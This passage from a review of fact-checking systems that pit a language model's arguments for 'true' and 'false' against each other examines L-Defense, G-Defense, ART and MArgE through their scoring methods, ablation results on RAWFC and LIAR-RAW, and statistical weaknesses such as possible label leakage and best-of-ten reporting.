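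The judge is the text-reading part of Flan-T5, a Google language model that the researchers trained further on labelled claims. It receives the claim, the sub-claims, all the explanations and a description of the graph in words, such as "Node 3 is connected to nodes 1 and 2 by incoming edges." It then predicts a label for the whole claim. Its macro-F1 on RAWFC is about three points higher than that of L-Defense.

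G-Defense reaches a verdict on the whole claim before it labels sub-claims 1, 2 and 3. GPT-3.5 then labels each sub-claim using that verdict and the two explanations, and G-Defense deletes the explanation that doesn't fit the label. The reader gets the remaining graph and a short summary. This is more informative than one explanation for the whole claim because it shows which parts are supposed to be true. But a wrong overall verdict can bias GPT-3.5 toward sub-claim labels that agree with it.

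### Arguments about arguments

G-Defense divides up the claim, whereas an argument tree divides up the case for and against it. The claim is at the top, with supporting and attacking arguments below it, and each of those can have supporters and attackers of its own. An attack on a supporting argument works much like a rebuttal, although in ART a single model writes both sides. (In another system, DebateCV, the two sides reply to each other in turn.)

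*ART* takes its method of passing strength up the tree from earlier work on formal argumentation and adds a tournament. The procedure is as follows:

1. A language model writes supporting and attacking arguments for the claim and, in a deeper tree, for each of those arguments.
2. A judge, also a language model, gives each argument a starting score τ between 0 and 1.
3. The judge compares every supporting argument with every attacking argument under the same parent, and picks the more persuasive one each time.
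4. ART turns the results into a tournament score θ for each argument.
5. It mixes the two scores and passes the results up to the claim.

The tournament score comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rank competitors from the results of their matches. The model assumes that argument a beats argument b with probability

P(a beats b) = θ_a / (θ_a + θ_b),

and ART looks for the values of θ that fit the results best, scaled to sum to one. The mixed score is τ′ = (1 − λ)τ + λθ. In most of the experiments λ is 0.5, so τ′ is just the average of the two scores.

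To pass strength upwards, ART combines the arguments on each side. Arguments with strengths s₁, s₂ and so on have a joint strength of

1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…,

so two supporters of strength 0.5 count as 0.75. ART then subtracts the weaker side's joint strength from the stronger side's. If the attackers lead by 0.3, the parent loses 30% of its score. If the supporters lead by 0.3, the parent moves 30% of the way from its score to 1.

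In an invented example, a system checks the false claim that lightning never strikes the same place twice. Each side has one argument, and each argument has one supporter and one attacker. The judge compares three pairs. Each pair has only one match, so the winner's θ is 1 and the loser's is 0.

| Argument | Starting score | Match | Mixed score | Final strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **For the claim:** people rarely see one spot struck twice | 0.6 | loses | 0.3 | 0.12 |
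| Its supporter: most fields go years without a strike | 0.4 | loses | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Its attacker: a rare event can still happen | 0.6 | wins | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| **Against the claim:** lightning hits some towers repeatedly | 0.6 | wins | 0.8 | 0.94 |
| Its supporter: cameras have recorded such strikes | 0.8 | wins | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Its attacker: towers are a special case | 0.4 | loses | 0.2 | 0.20 |

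The attacker of the argument for the claim leads its supporter by 0.6, so that argument loses 60% of its initial 0.3 and ends at 0.12. The supporter of the argument against the claim leads by 0.7, so that argument moves 70% of the way from 0.8 to 1 and ends at 0.94. The argument against the claim therefore leads the argument for it by 0.82. If the claim starts at 0.5, it loses 82% of that and ends at 0.09. ART labels a claim true only if its final score is above 0.5, so it labels this one *false*.

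Without the tournament, the starting scores alone would have given 0.36. The verdict would be the same but less decisive, and *ART* reports this general pattern: the tournament pushes scores away from 0.5. (The paper has an example of its own in which arguments at 0.7 and 0.4 raise a claim from 0.5 to 0.8. Its formulas give 0.65, which leads to the same verdict.)

Most of the reported tests use a much simpler tree, with one argument for the claim, one against it and nothing below them, so there is only one match. Averaging the winner's score with 1 puts it at 0.5 or higher, and averaging the loser's with 0 puts it at 0.5 or lower. If the claim starts at 0.5, the verdict depends only on which argument the judge preferred, and the other scores affect only how confident the verdict looks.

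The tests covered medical exam questions, multi-step general-knowledge questions, and common misconceptions, all rewritten as true or false statements. ART retrieves no documents, so the arguments depend on what the language model learned in training. The comparison systems were direct prompting, prompting for step-by-step reasoning, and ArgLLM, an older argument-tree system without the tournament. With Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, ART usually beat ArgLLM, and it often improved on the direct verdicts of the smaller models that wrote the arguments. On the misconceptions, Llama 3.1 8B was right 63.0% of the time when prompted directly, and ART was right 75.6% of the time when the same model wrote the arguments.

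However, that comparison adds a much stronger model as judge. When prompted directly, Llama 3.3 70B scored 76.0% on the medical claims, 81.0% on general knowledge and 81.6% on the misconceptions. ART scored 69.0%, 75.8% and 79.4% when the same model wrote and judged the arguments, and no other version of ART in the paper matched direct prompting. When the smaller models judged their own arguments, ART beat step-by-step reasoning in only four of twelve comparisons. The case for ART therefore has to rest on its other aim of giving people a verdict they can trace to particular arguments and challenge.

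Adding another layer made ART much less accurate. With the 70-billion-parameter model and a tree like the one in the example, accuracy fell to 56.0%, 58.2% and 63.0%. ArgLLM's accuracy fell much less, or rose, with deeper trees, so the tournament may be partly responsible. In a small tree, one wrong choice by the judge changes an argument's score a lot, and a deeper tree has more such choices. Adding arguments to each side did less harm than adding a layer. With two on each side instead of one, accuracy rose in nine of fifteen cases and fell in six.

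*MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses three models instead of one to generate arguments. Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and the smaller Phi-3 Mini each write a tree of arguments about the same claim without reading the others' trees. MArgE merges the three trees, and GPT-4o-mini rates each argument for relevance, factuality and ambiguity. A formula equivalent to ART's then passes the strengths up to the claim, but MArgE has no tournament.

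MArgE doesn't assign its models a label to argue for. Each model gives up to three arguments about the claim and chooses which side each one supports, so all nine could support the same side. This avoids forcing a model to defend something false, but it means that no model has to look for the best case against a common misconception.

Duplicate arguments are again a problem when MArgE merges the trees. If all three models give the same supporting argument, GPT-4o-mini rates it 0.5 each time, and MArgE keeps all three copies, their joint strength is 1 − 0.5³, or 0.875. One version of MArgE therefore combines arguments whose meanings are close enough, while a simpler version keeps them all.

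Ng and colleagues tested MArgE on 500 claims from each of the three sources used for ART. They report that it can significantly outperform the individual models, GPT-4o-mini, ArgLLM, and a debate between two of the writers judged by GPT-4o-mini. In one example, about Americans going to college, GPT-4o-mini reasoned step by step and wrongly answered *false*. MArgE gave the claim a strength of 0.837 and correctly labelled it *true*, after GPT-4o-mini rated two of the weaker arguments at 0.05.

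GPT-4o-mini still strongly influences the result because its ratings determine how much each argument counts. In one version, it also rates the truth of the claim itself, and that rating becomes the claim's starting score. This score is close to a direct verdict, which the arguments then adjust.

The table compares these designs with L-Defense.

| System | Who writes the cases | What evidence each side sees | Who compares them | Was the comparer trained on labelled claims? |
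|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-Defense | ChatGPT or Llama 2 | Its own ten sentences from news reports | RoBERTa | Yes |
| RAFTS | GPT-3.5 or Mistral 7B | The same five documents | The model that wrote them | No, but its prompt has up to ten labelled examples |
| CRAVE | A large language model | The same Wikipedia paragraphs | The language model, then RoBERTa | Only RoBERTa |
| Entailment-based system | One of five language models | Its own pile of sentences | RoBERTa or XLNet in the best versions | Yes |
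| G-Defense | Usually GPT-3.5, for each sub-claim | The same five sentences for each sub-claim | Flan-T5 | Yes |
| ART | One Llama or Mistral model | No documents | Llama 3.3 70B or the writer, then a formula | No |
| MArgE | Three small models, with no assigned label | No documents | GPT-4o-mini rates the arguments, then a formula combines them | No |

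## Does the correct label really get the better explanation?

All of these designs work only if the judge can detect a difference between the two cases. If a model could argue equally well for *true* and for *false*, the judge would learn nothing about the correct label from reading both arguments. L-Defense and G-Defense assume that the case for the correct label tends to be more informative and sounder.

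Wang and colleagues have become more cautious about this. In the L-Defense paper, they wrote that the two explanations "will always possess a relative strength in confidence". In the 2026 paper, they wrote only that the correct side "tends to" have better evidence and is "more likely" to have the better explanation.

### Why the assumption is plausible

One reason to expect a better explanation for the correct label is that real events usually leave traces, such as witnesses, documents and later consequences, that reporters can describe in detail. An invented event leaves little except people repeating the story. A model arguing for the correct label can therefore use specific facts, while a model arguing for the wrong one has to stretch whatever evidence it has, which the judge should be able to notice.

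G-Defense gives the example of a true claim that someone named a new species of amphibian *Dermophis donaldtrumpi* as an unflattering reference to the US president. GPT-3.5's explanation for *true* was that a company called EnviroBuild had paid for the naming rights and chose the name because of Trump's position on climate change. Its explanation for *false* was that the name referred to Trump's climate policy, which if anything supports the claim. Wang and colleagues suggest that without solid evidence, language models have difficulty producing convincing explanations for a wrong label.

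The argument is weaker for false claims. Journalists rarely report that something did not happen until a rumour has spread far enough for someone to check it, and RAWFC leaves out everything published after the fact-check, so the model arguing for *false* can often only point out that nobody reported the event. The case for the correct label should therefore have a bigger advantage on true claims than on false ones.

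### What the ratings show

Wang and colleagues tested the assumption on the 200 test claims in RAWFC, of which 66 are false, 67 half true and 67 true. ChatGPT rated the explanations from 1 to 5 for informativeness (whether the text adds background or context) and soundness (whether it "seems valid and logical"). The table gives the average ratings.

| Correct label | Informativeness of case for *false* | Informativeness of case for *true* | Soundness of case for *false* | Soundness of case for *true* |
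|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | 4.06 | 3.95 | 4.21 | 3.88 |
| Half | 3.98 | 4.28 | 4.09 | 4.10 |
| True | 3.85 | 4.46 | 3.92 | 4.45 |

The case for the correct label averages higher in both soundness and informativeness, whether the claim is true or false. It leads in soundness by 0.53 on true claims and 0.33 on false ones, and in informativeness by 0.61 on true claims but only 0.11 on false ones.

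A judge who picked the more informative text would therefore lean towards *true*. Even on half-true claims, the case for *true* leads by 0.30. The judge could correct for this by choosing *true* only when that case leads by more than 0.25, halfway between the averages for true claims (0.61) and false claims (−0.11). Both averages would then be on the correct side of the threshold, 0.36 away from it. For soundness, the halfway point is 0.10 and the distance is 0.43. A classifier trained on labelled claims can learn a correction like this, but a person reading a single pair of explanations would have no reason to make one.

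The averages don't show how often the correct case gets the higher rating, because that also depends on how much the difference between the two ratings varies from claim to claim, which the paper does not report. For example, if the differences follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ and the correct case leads by m on average, it gets the higher rating with probability Φ(m/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

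| Judge picks the text that is | σ | Right on false claims | Right on true claims | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sounder | 1 | 63% | 70% | 67% |
| Sounder | 0.5 | 75% | 86% | 80% |
| More informative | 1 | 54% | 73% | 64% |
| More informative | 0.5 | 59% | 89% | 74% |

All of these are better than guessing, but even 80% would give one claim in five the wrong verdict. The calculation omits half-true claims, for which both choices are wrong, and ties, which would be common if the ratings are whole numbers. With σ = 1, the average over 66 claims would have a standard error of 1/√66, or about 0.12, so the lead of 0.11 in informativeness on false claims could easily be chance.

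ChatGPT is also a questionable rater. It may have seen some of these claims in training, and a rater that knows the right answer will probably find the wrong case less sound, however well someone argues it. To check ChatGPT's ratings, Wang and colleagues had ten volunteers rate several systems' explanations of 30 claims. The volunteers ranked the systems in roughly the same order as ChatGPT but used much more of the scale. For explanations written by language models, average soundness ranged from 4.43 to 4.77 in ChatGPT's ratings and from 2.84 to 3.89 in the volunteers'. People might therefore find a larger difference between a right case and a wrong one than ChatGPT did, but the volunteers did not rate opposing pairs.

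People also disagree about individual explanations. When five annotators rated explanations for the G-Defense paper, their agreement on soundness was 0.13 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.30 after adjusting for annotators who used the rating scale differently. They agreed much more on which systems were best overall, but a judge of competing explanations has to assess one pair at a time.

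In the same paper, Wang and colleagues repeated the test on RAWFC with GPT-4 as the rater. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 wrote the explanations, and GPT-3.5 also wrote a set from a simpler prompt. The case for the correct label again generally scored higher, "consistently" on true claims and "usually" on false ones. The scores were closer on half-true claims. For true claims, Llama 3.1's cases for *true* averaged 4.15 for informativeness and 4.33 for soundness, while its cases for *false* averaged 3.57 on both.

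The result therefore holds for more than one writer, prompt and rater. GPT-4 wrote none of the explanations it rated. However, the claims came from the same dataset, and GPT-4 could also have known the answers.

Results from Kumar and colleagues point the other way. Their untrained judges' scores on RAWFC were scattered around 33, about what random guessing among three equally common labels would give. If the case for the correct label were plainly better, these models should have scored well above that, at least on claims that were simply true or false. The difference that ChatGPT and GPT-4 found on average may be too small for a weak model to use on individual claims.

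### How the wrong case can look as good or better

Poor retrieval can remove the correct side's advantage before the model writes anything. L-Defense had mostly irrelevant sentences for the claim about Harvard and slow iPhones, so ChatGPT padded the case for *true* with falling iPhone shipments and the frustration of gamers who don't use Apple products. In the case for *false*, ChatGPT dismissed all the evidence it had, including "complaints about slow performance after software updates". Those complaints were probably the most relevant evidence, given what Snopes found about updates and worn batteries.

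Wang and colleagues present the true claim about lions eating a suspected poacher as an example in which the correct side has the sounder case, but this is hard to accept. To argue for *true*, ChatGPT cited a man who was hunting illegally with two others when an elephant surprised them, and inferred that his death resulted from illegal hunting, although the claim is about lions. The case for *false*, that no sentence described such an attack by lions, seems to have been accurate. L-Defense still answered *true*, so its classifier presumably relied on something other than the quality of the arguments.

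How strongly a lack of evidence counts against a claim depends on how likely the search was to find evidence if the claim were true. Suppose that nobody ever reports an event that did not happen. If a search finds a report of a real event nine times in ten, then finding nothing is ten times as likely when the claim is false as when it is true. If the search succeeds only three times in ten, finding nothing is only about 1.4 times as likely. ChatGPT may write the same sentence about a lack of evidence in both cases, and the judge has no information about how good the search was.

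Models can also invent facts. In its case for *false* on another part of the amphibian claim, GPT-3.5 simply stated that no newly discovered species had that name. Wang and colleagues call this explanation shallow, and a reader could easily reject it when the opposing case gives details. But if GPT-3.5 had also invented an expert who had searched for the species and found no record, the explanation might have scored higher for informativeness, because new information raises that rating. Without the source documents, the judges in L-Defense and RAFTS could not have checked such a detail.

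### When both cases are equally strong

A claim can be half true because one part is right and another is wrong. One example in the G-Defense paper is the claim that the US Congress passed the 22nd Amendment, which limits presidents to two terms, to prevent Franklin Roosevelt from being re-elected. Congress did pass the amendment, but in 1947, two years after Roosevelt's death. A model could write a good case for *true* based on the amendment's passage and a good case for *false* based on the supposed motive.

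Two cases can also be equally strong because reliable sources disagree about a single fact, or equally weak because nobody has any evidence. RAWFC has a single label for mixed and unproven claims, so L-Defense cannot learn from it to tell all of these situations apart. L-Defense's evidence sorter also treats them all as ties.

The ratings fit this treatment on average, since the two justifications for half-true claims scored 4.09 and 4.10 for soundness. Kumar and colleagues give examples in which their trained judge correctly labeled a claim *half-true* when given two confident justifications. In one, Llama wrote in the supporting text that the claim appeared accurate and in the refuting text that inconsistencies undermined it. A pair like this could equally come from conflicting sources, or from a fluent model with no evidence.

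Comparing the two cases gives only the difference between them. Two cases that each deserve 4.5 for soundness and two that each deserve 2 both differ by zero, although the first pair suggests conflicting evidence and the second suggests none. Allen and Chhikara avoid this by having a language model return two separate values for a statement, one for whether it could verify the statement and one for whether it could refute it. This gives four possible results:

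| | Could refute | Could not refute |
|---|---|---|
| **Could verify** | Conflicting | True |
| **Could not verify** | False | No evidence either way |

Competing explanations could work similarly if the judge rated each one against a fixed standard before comparing them. This would be easier if the writer could say it had no argument to offer, as RAFTS allows. A partly true claim would still come out as conflicting, but splitting it into parts first can help. For example, G-Defense split a claim about the 22nd Amendment, labelling the part about its passing true and the part about its supposed purpose false.

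Some datasets label these situations separately. *Take It Easy* (Yang and Rocha, 2024) used two such datasets to study direct verdicts. AVeriTeC has claims from 50 fact-checking organisations, with evidence in the form of questions and answers drawn from websites. PubHealth has health claims, with the full text of fact-checks or news reviews as evidence. The table gives GPT-4's F1 for each label, on a scale from 0 to 100.

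| Label in AVeriTeC (PubHealth) | AVeriTeC | PubHealth |
|---|---|---|
| Supported (true) | 83.5 | 80.6 |
| Refuted (false) | 91.5 | 73.0 |
| Not enough evidence (unproven) | 65.9 | 18.2 |
| Conflicting evidence or cherry-picking (mixture) | 45.5 | 42.0 |

Training did not remove the difficulty. A 3-billion-parameter model that Yang and Rocha trained on AVeriTeC matched GPT-4 on claims with too little evidence but scored only 32.7 on claims with conflicting evidence. Both labels are harder to learn because they are rare. Of the 500 AVeriTeC test claims, 38 had conflicting evidence and 35 had too little.

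None of these systems wrote two opposing cases, so the problem is not specific to competing explanations. But a judge that looks only at the difference between two cases has an additional problem, because it can't tell one kind of tie from the other. Even if it labelled every supported and refuted claim correctly and recognised every tie, it would have to guess which kind each tie was. It would be right on about 93% of the 500 claims, but its F1 would be only about 50 for each of the two rare labels. The same judge would get a perfect score on a dataset with a single label for all ties.

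### Would better writers help?

A better writer could improve both cases, so the effect on the difference between them is hard to predict. The difference is likely to shrink, though, because ratings can't exceed 5. On true claims, the correct case already averages 4.45 for soundness and could rise by at most 0.55, while the wrong case averages 3.92 and could rise by up to 1.08.

Some explanations for the wrong label were also weak because the model didn't follow the prompt. GPT-3.5 was asked to explain why it was true that the 22nd Amendment was meant to stop Roosevelt's re-election, and it wrote that this was not the amendment's purpose. Wang and colleagues count such failures as an advantage for the judge, but a more capable model would probably fail this way less often.

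Tone is another clue that the judge could lose. On the false claim that aspirin easily treats COVID-19, GPT-3.5 wrote only that aspirin "may have a beneficial effect" when arguing for *true*, but was much more direct when arguing for *false*. Kumar and colleagues examined which words their trained judges gave the most attention, a rough indication of what influenced the verdict. These included "supported by multiple sources" for a true claim and "the claim is unfounded and lacks merit" for a "pants-fire" claim. On a mostly true claim, the judge gave more attention to percentages in the supporting case, so it did not attend only to tone. A writer that sounded equally sure of both sides would still make the judge's job harder.

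In the same study, however, verdicts were better when the justifications were better written. When RoBERTa judged claims from RAWFC, its macro-F1 ranged from 49 with Gemma's justifications to 88 with Llama's, although Gemma and Llama are similar in size. Three of the five language models that rated these justifications also preferred Llama's on every quality they assessed. Perhaps a model that writes better is also more likely to pick out the decisive fact when the evidence contains one. All the models that wrote justifications are far weaker than today's best, so the trend may not hold for stronger models.

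A writer can also make an explanation more persuasive without adding evidence. *Beyond Evidence* (2026) used GPT-4.1 to play people who believed or disbelieved various news claims. Audiences whose beliefs matched the misinformation found explanations better when they took account of how believers reason. The technique was meant to improve corrections of false claims, but a model could also use it to defend them.

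The case for the correct label will probably keep its advantage when the judge can check decisive evidence. When there is little evidence, a more capable writer is likely to make the two cases harder to tell apart, unless models argue better for answers they believe. A fluent case for the wrong label can mislead people too.

### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it gives the reasons that led a model to its answer. An argument for an assigned label is not meant to be faithful, but researchers can still check whether its reasons fit the evidence and whether the verdict depends on them.

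Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested something similar on models that did choose their own answers. Each model read short profiles of several candidates, picked one as the answer to a question, and named a fact that was missing from the profile of a candidate it had rejected. Rastogi then added a sentence stating that fact to the profile and asked again. On one question about which film's director died later, Llama 3.1 8B had rejected *The Hole in the Wall* because the profile did not mention the director's death. After Rastogi added a sentence about a death in 2010, the model switched to that film. An irrelevant sentence of about the same length did not change its answer.

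The stated reason sometimes influenced the models' choice, but the choice also depended on which profile the text was added to. With three models and four candidates per question, cases where the missing fact changed the choice and the irrelevant sentence didn't were about 3.6 times as common as the reverse. After correcting for multiple comparisons, Rastogi found no significant difference with three other models, or with the original three when there were six candidates. In the six-candidate test, even an irrelevant sentence changed the choice more often when added to the profile the model had criticised than to one it had not mentioned.

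About 32% of the specific complaints were wrong, because the profile did contain the fact that the model described as missing. Fact-checking explanations that rely on missing evidence may have the same problem. When a model writes that none of the sentences support a claim, a system could check the sentences before passing the explanation to the judge.

Rastogi's method could also test whether a verdict on competing explanations depends on the reasons in them. For the claim about Nancy Pelosi, a researcher could add an invented sentence reporting the ruling that ChatGPT could not find, have ChatGPT rewrite both cases, and see whether L-Defense changed its verdict. If adding an irrelevant sentence changed verdicts just as often across many claims, the missing evidence would probably not be the real reason for the verdicts.

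## Does comparing the two explanations make automatic verdicts more accurate?

L-Defense and G-Defense both judge claims more accurately than the language model that writes their explanations does when asked directly for a verdict. The improvement is large on claims from Snopes and small on claims from PolitiFact. It could come from the second explanation, the retrieved evidence or the trained judge, because both systems add all three.

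Wang and colleagues tested both systems on the 200 Snopes claims in RAWFC's test set and the 1,251 PolitiFact claims in LIAR-RAW's test set, none of which were used in training. The PolitiFact claims have six labels, and the number of claims per label ranges from 86 for "pants-fire" to 263 for "half-true". LIAR-RAW also has less evidence, averaging 96 sentences per claim compared with 157 in RAWFC. Random guessing would give a macro-F1 of about 33 on RAWFC and 16 on LIAR-RAW.

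### Scores on the two test sets

| System | RAWFC | LIAR-RAW |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, direct verdict from the claim alone | 44.43 | 25.11 |
| GPT-3.5, direct verdict with all the news reports | 39.31 | 21.90 |
| FactLLaMA, trained on claims alone | 53.76 | 29.98 |
| FactLLaMA with retrieved evidence | 55.65 | 30.44 |
| L-Defense, explanations by Llama 2 | 60.12 | 31.40 |
| L-Defense, explanations by GPT-3.5 | 61.20 | 30.53 |
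| G-Defense | 64.31 | 31.55 |

FactLLaMA is a 7-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on labelled claims, and its second version also takes search-engine evidence as input. GPT-3.5 did worse with the news reports than without them. Wang and colleagues suggest that the large amount of unfiltered text biased it.

On RAWFC, the GPT-3.5 version of L-Defense scores almost 17 points higher than GPT-3.5's direct verdict and 5.6 points higher than FactLLaMA with evidence. G-Defense scores another 3.1 points higher. On LIAR-RAW, the better version of L-Defense beats FactLLaMA with evidence by just under a point, and G-Defense adds only 0.15. FactLLaMA without evidence scores 29.98 there. G-Defense, which uses retrieval, sub-claims and pairs of explanations, therefore scores about 1.6 points higher than a model that relies only on the claim and its training.

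Wang and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to RAWFC's richer evidence and more complex claims. The labels probably matter too. Cases for *true* and *false* may help a judge place a claim on one side or the other, but they offer little help in choosing between "barely-true" and "half-true".

The 17-point lead over a direct verdict is also weak evidence that the explanations help, because the judge in L-Defense was trained on these labels and GPT-3.5 was not. Training can have a large effect by itself. Llama 2 scored 36.77 on RAWFC when prompted directly, 17 points less than FactLLaMA, a model of similar size that was trained on claims alone.

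### Removing one of the explanations

Ablations give a better idea of what the second explanation contributes. In one version of G-Defense, Wang and colleagues removed the assigned label from the prompt, so that GPT-3.5 wrote a single explanation of each sub-claim according to its own analysis. Macro-F1 fell from 65.65 to 55.94 on RAWFC and from 32.09 to 29.46 on LIAR-RAW. (The full system scores slightly higher here than in the table above, which gives averages over three runs.)

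They suggest that a single explanation can be one-sided, and that a judge who sees both may notice if the other case is better.

Another version kept the pairs but did not split the claim, so GPT-3.5 wrote one argument that the whole claim was true and one that it was false. This is the method in its simplest form, and it scored only 56.10 on RAWFC and 28.52 on LIAR-RAW. The RAWFC score is about the same as FactLLaMA's with evidence, and the LIAR-RAW score is below FactLLaMA's without evidence.

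Much of the benefit of adding a second explanation may therefore depend on splitting the claim into sub-claims. Testing this would require the score for a single explanation of an undivided claim, which the paper does not report. A score of about 46 on RAWFC would mean that the second explanation adds 9.7 points with or without splitting, while a score of about 56 would mean that it helps only when the claim is split.

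L-Defense also does not split claims and still scores about 60 on RAWFC, but it selects separate sentences for each side. Wang and colleagues tested the parts of L-Defense on RAWFC, using the version in which Llama 2 writes the explanations.

| Version of L-Defense | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Full system | 60.12 |
| Random sentences from the reports instead of selected ones | 56.35 |
| Two texts, but no assigned label | 55.98 |
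| Explanations written without any sentences | 52.51 |
| Judge reads the selected sentences instead of explanations | 51.83 |
| ChatGPT as the judge instead of the trained RoBERTa | 29.71 |

Turning the selected sentences into explanations raises the score by about 8 points. The component that sorts the sentences also produces a temporary verdict during training, which scored 50.69, so a judge given only the selected sentences scores barely higher than that component.

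The version without an assigned label best isolates the effect of the method. Llama 2 still writes two texts, one from each list of sentences, but isn't told which label each should support. The judge still receives two texts, yet the score is 4.1 points lower. This is some evidence that making the model argue for a label helps, apart from any benefit of giving the judge more to read. However, this drop is less than half the size of the one in G-Defense, where removing the assigned label also removed one of the texts.

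### The judge needs training

The largest drop came from replacing the judge. ChatGPT scored 44.43 when it was given only the claim and 29.71 when it was given the two explanations, so the explanations made its verdicts much worse. RoBERTa, a far smaller model, scored 60.12 with explanations from the same system. The explanations evidently contain information about the correct label, but a model not trained for this task may use it poorly.

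Part of the problem may be that Llama 2 wrote the explanations. Its direct verdicts were worse than ChatGPT's, and its arguments for wrong labels could have led ChatGPT to misjudge claims it would otherwise have got right.

ChatGPT's average recall was 38.88, which means that it was right on about 78 of the 200 claims. Its macro-F1 was nine points lower, which suggests that it used the three labels very unevenly. The paper does not report which label it favoured, but a judge faced with two confident arguments could easily choose *half*. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in DebateCV, the fact-checking system whose two sides reply to each other. Its untrained moderator tended to give neutral verdicts even when the evidence was decisive, and fine-tuning corrected this.

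G-Defense's scores fell less after the same change. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, it scored 47.68 on RAWFC, three points above GPT-3.5's direct verdict. On LIAR-RAW it scored 19.45, almost six points below the direct verdict. Sub-claims may make the explanations easier to compare, but comparing them still did not reliably improve an untrained judge's verdicts.

The ablations cannot show whether the trained judge weighs the arguments or relies on shortcuts in the wording, because either would produce good scores on claims of the same kind.

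### One summary or two justifications?

*Entailed Opinion Matters* (Kumar, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the same experiments as the entailment-based study described earlier. Besides the two justifications, each of the five language models wrote a neutral summary of what the evidence showed about a claim. Each text was limited to 150 words. The researchers then gave various judges either the summary or the two justifications. The table shows the judges' macro-F1 on RAWFC.

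| Judge | With one summary | With two justifications | Judges that did better with two |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa or XLNet, trained | 48–62 | 46–88 | 8 of 10 |
| Larger language models, fine-tuned | 40–71 | 30–82 | 3 of 10 |
| The same language models, prompted only | 38–62 | 24–43 | 0 of 5 |

The untrained judges lost 14 to 27 points when they read two justifications instead of a summary. All five also did worse on LIAR-RAW. This agrees with the result for ChatGPT in L-Defense. A neutral summary usually leans towards a verdict, so the judge only has to turn it into a label. With two one-sided texts, the judge has to settle the disagreement itself.

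Adding the second explanation seems to help the small trained judges a great deal, and all ten improved on LIAR-RAW. But these scores may be unreliable, because one of the published prompts may have revealed the correct answers. This prompt, used to sort the evidence, gave the language model the claim, a sentence and a line that reads "Label for Claim". If that line contained the fact-checkers' verdict for test claims as well as training claims, the verdict influenced which sentences went to each side, and a trained judge could have learned to recover it from the explanations.

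The prompts for writing the justifications also include an instruction not to mention a label, with a slot for that label. It is unclear whether the slot held the assigned label or the correct one. If it held the correct one, the answer could have leaked into the justifications, which could explain why the system did surprisingly well on claims that had no evidence to sort. But judges that read Gemma's justifications did not improve on RAWFC, and the untrained judges did badly, so the justifications can't have stated the answers openly.

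One of the paper's examples also suggests that the trained judge did not decide by picking the better argument. The claim was that *The Irish Times* had published a column by Fintan O'Toole expressing pity for the United States over Donald Trump's leadership during the pandemic. Llama's supporting justification relied on O'Toole's standing and the newspaper's reputation. Its refuting justification described the column in some detail but wrongly concluded that it did not express pity for the country. The judge correctly answered *true*, although the refuting justification contained far more information about the column.

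*Detecting Manipulated Contents Using Knowledge-Grounded Inference* (2025) reports an even more surprising score on these datasets, an F1 of 0.915 against 0.314 for the best earlier system. Its system used evidence supplied with the datasets, which also contain the fact-checkers' own justifications. L-Defense does not use those justifications, but if this system's evidence included them, it had access to the answers. That is only a guess, but such a large jump needs an explanation before anyone credits it to a better method.

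### Chance, selection and memory

With 200 claims and an accuracy of about 60%, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 3.5 points. When two systems are tested on the same claims, the difference in their accuracy depends only on the claims that exactly one system gets right. If these make up a share d of n claims, the standard error of the difference is roughly √(d/n).

The L-Defense and G-Defense papers don't report d. It was a little over a fifth in Pavlíček and colleagues' comparisons of a direct verdict with a two-sided procedure. If d is 0.25, the standard error is about 3.5 points on RAWFC and 1.4 on LIAR-RAW. These standard errors are for accuracy, so they are only a rough guide for macro-F1.

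By this estimate, the 9.7-point drop when G-Defense lost its second explanation is 2.8 standard errors, so it is probably real. The 2.6-point drop on LIAR-RAW is 1.9 standard errors, which is borderline. The 4.1 points that L-Defense lost without assigned labels, and the 3.1-point gap between L-Defense and G-Defense, could easily be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues report very small p-values for G-Defense's lead over L-Defense, 0.0003 on RAWFC and 0.00009 on LIAR-RAW. They got these by training the systems five times with different random seeds, so the test shows that the lead holds when the systems are retrained on the same data. It doesn't show whether the lead would hold on a different set of 200 claims.

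The published scores for L-Defense are also the best of ten runs. The best of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. If L-Defense varies as much between runs as G-Defense, whose scores on RAWFC had a spread of 1.2 points, reporting the best run would add almost two points. When Kumar and colleagues reran the Llama 2 version, they got 56 on RAWFC and 29 on LIAR-RAW, compared with the published 60 and 31. Those lower scores put L-Defense level with FactLLaMA with evidence on RAWFC and slightly behind it on LIAR-RAW. G-Defense's published scores are averages, so its real lead over L-Defense may be larger than the published gap.

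GPT-3.5's training data may have included the fact-checks, which could also inflate the scores. Without any retrieved sentences, G-Defense scored 55.76 on RAWFC, 11 points above GPT-3.5's direct verdict. Some of that gain comes from training the judge. But a model that has partly memorized a fact-check may also produce telling details when it argues for the correct label, even if its direct verdict is wrong. The method would then seem to work better on famous claims than on new ones.

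A test on claims that first appeared after the model's training would avoid this. Another safeguard is to check whether a system still gives a verdict when the evidence is irrelevant. When Pavlíček and colleagues replaced the relevant evidence with passages about other claims, their systems still gave a definite verdict on 7% to 14% of the claims and declined to decide on the rest.

### The missing control

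Writing two explanations takes more computation than writing one. For the rumour about sea salt, which has five sub-claims, GPT-3.5 has to run twelve times before the verdict: once to split the claim, once to find the dependencies and ten times to write explanations. A direct verdict takes one run. The extra runs might improve accuracy however the model uses them.

A fair experiment would use the same writer, evidence and training claims throughout, and compare four conditions with equal computation:

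1. One explanation for each label.
2. Two explanations with no assigned label.
3. One neutral explanation as long as the pair.
4. Repeated direct verdicts, with the most common one as the answer.

If the first condition did no better than the second or third, the benefit would come from the extra text. If it did no better than the fourth, the benefit would come from repetition. L-Defense's version without assigned labels resembles the second condition. Neither paper by Wang and colleagues includes the third or fourth.

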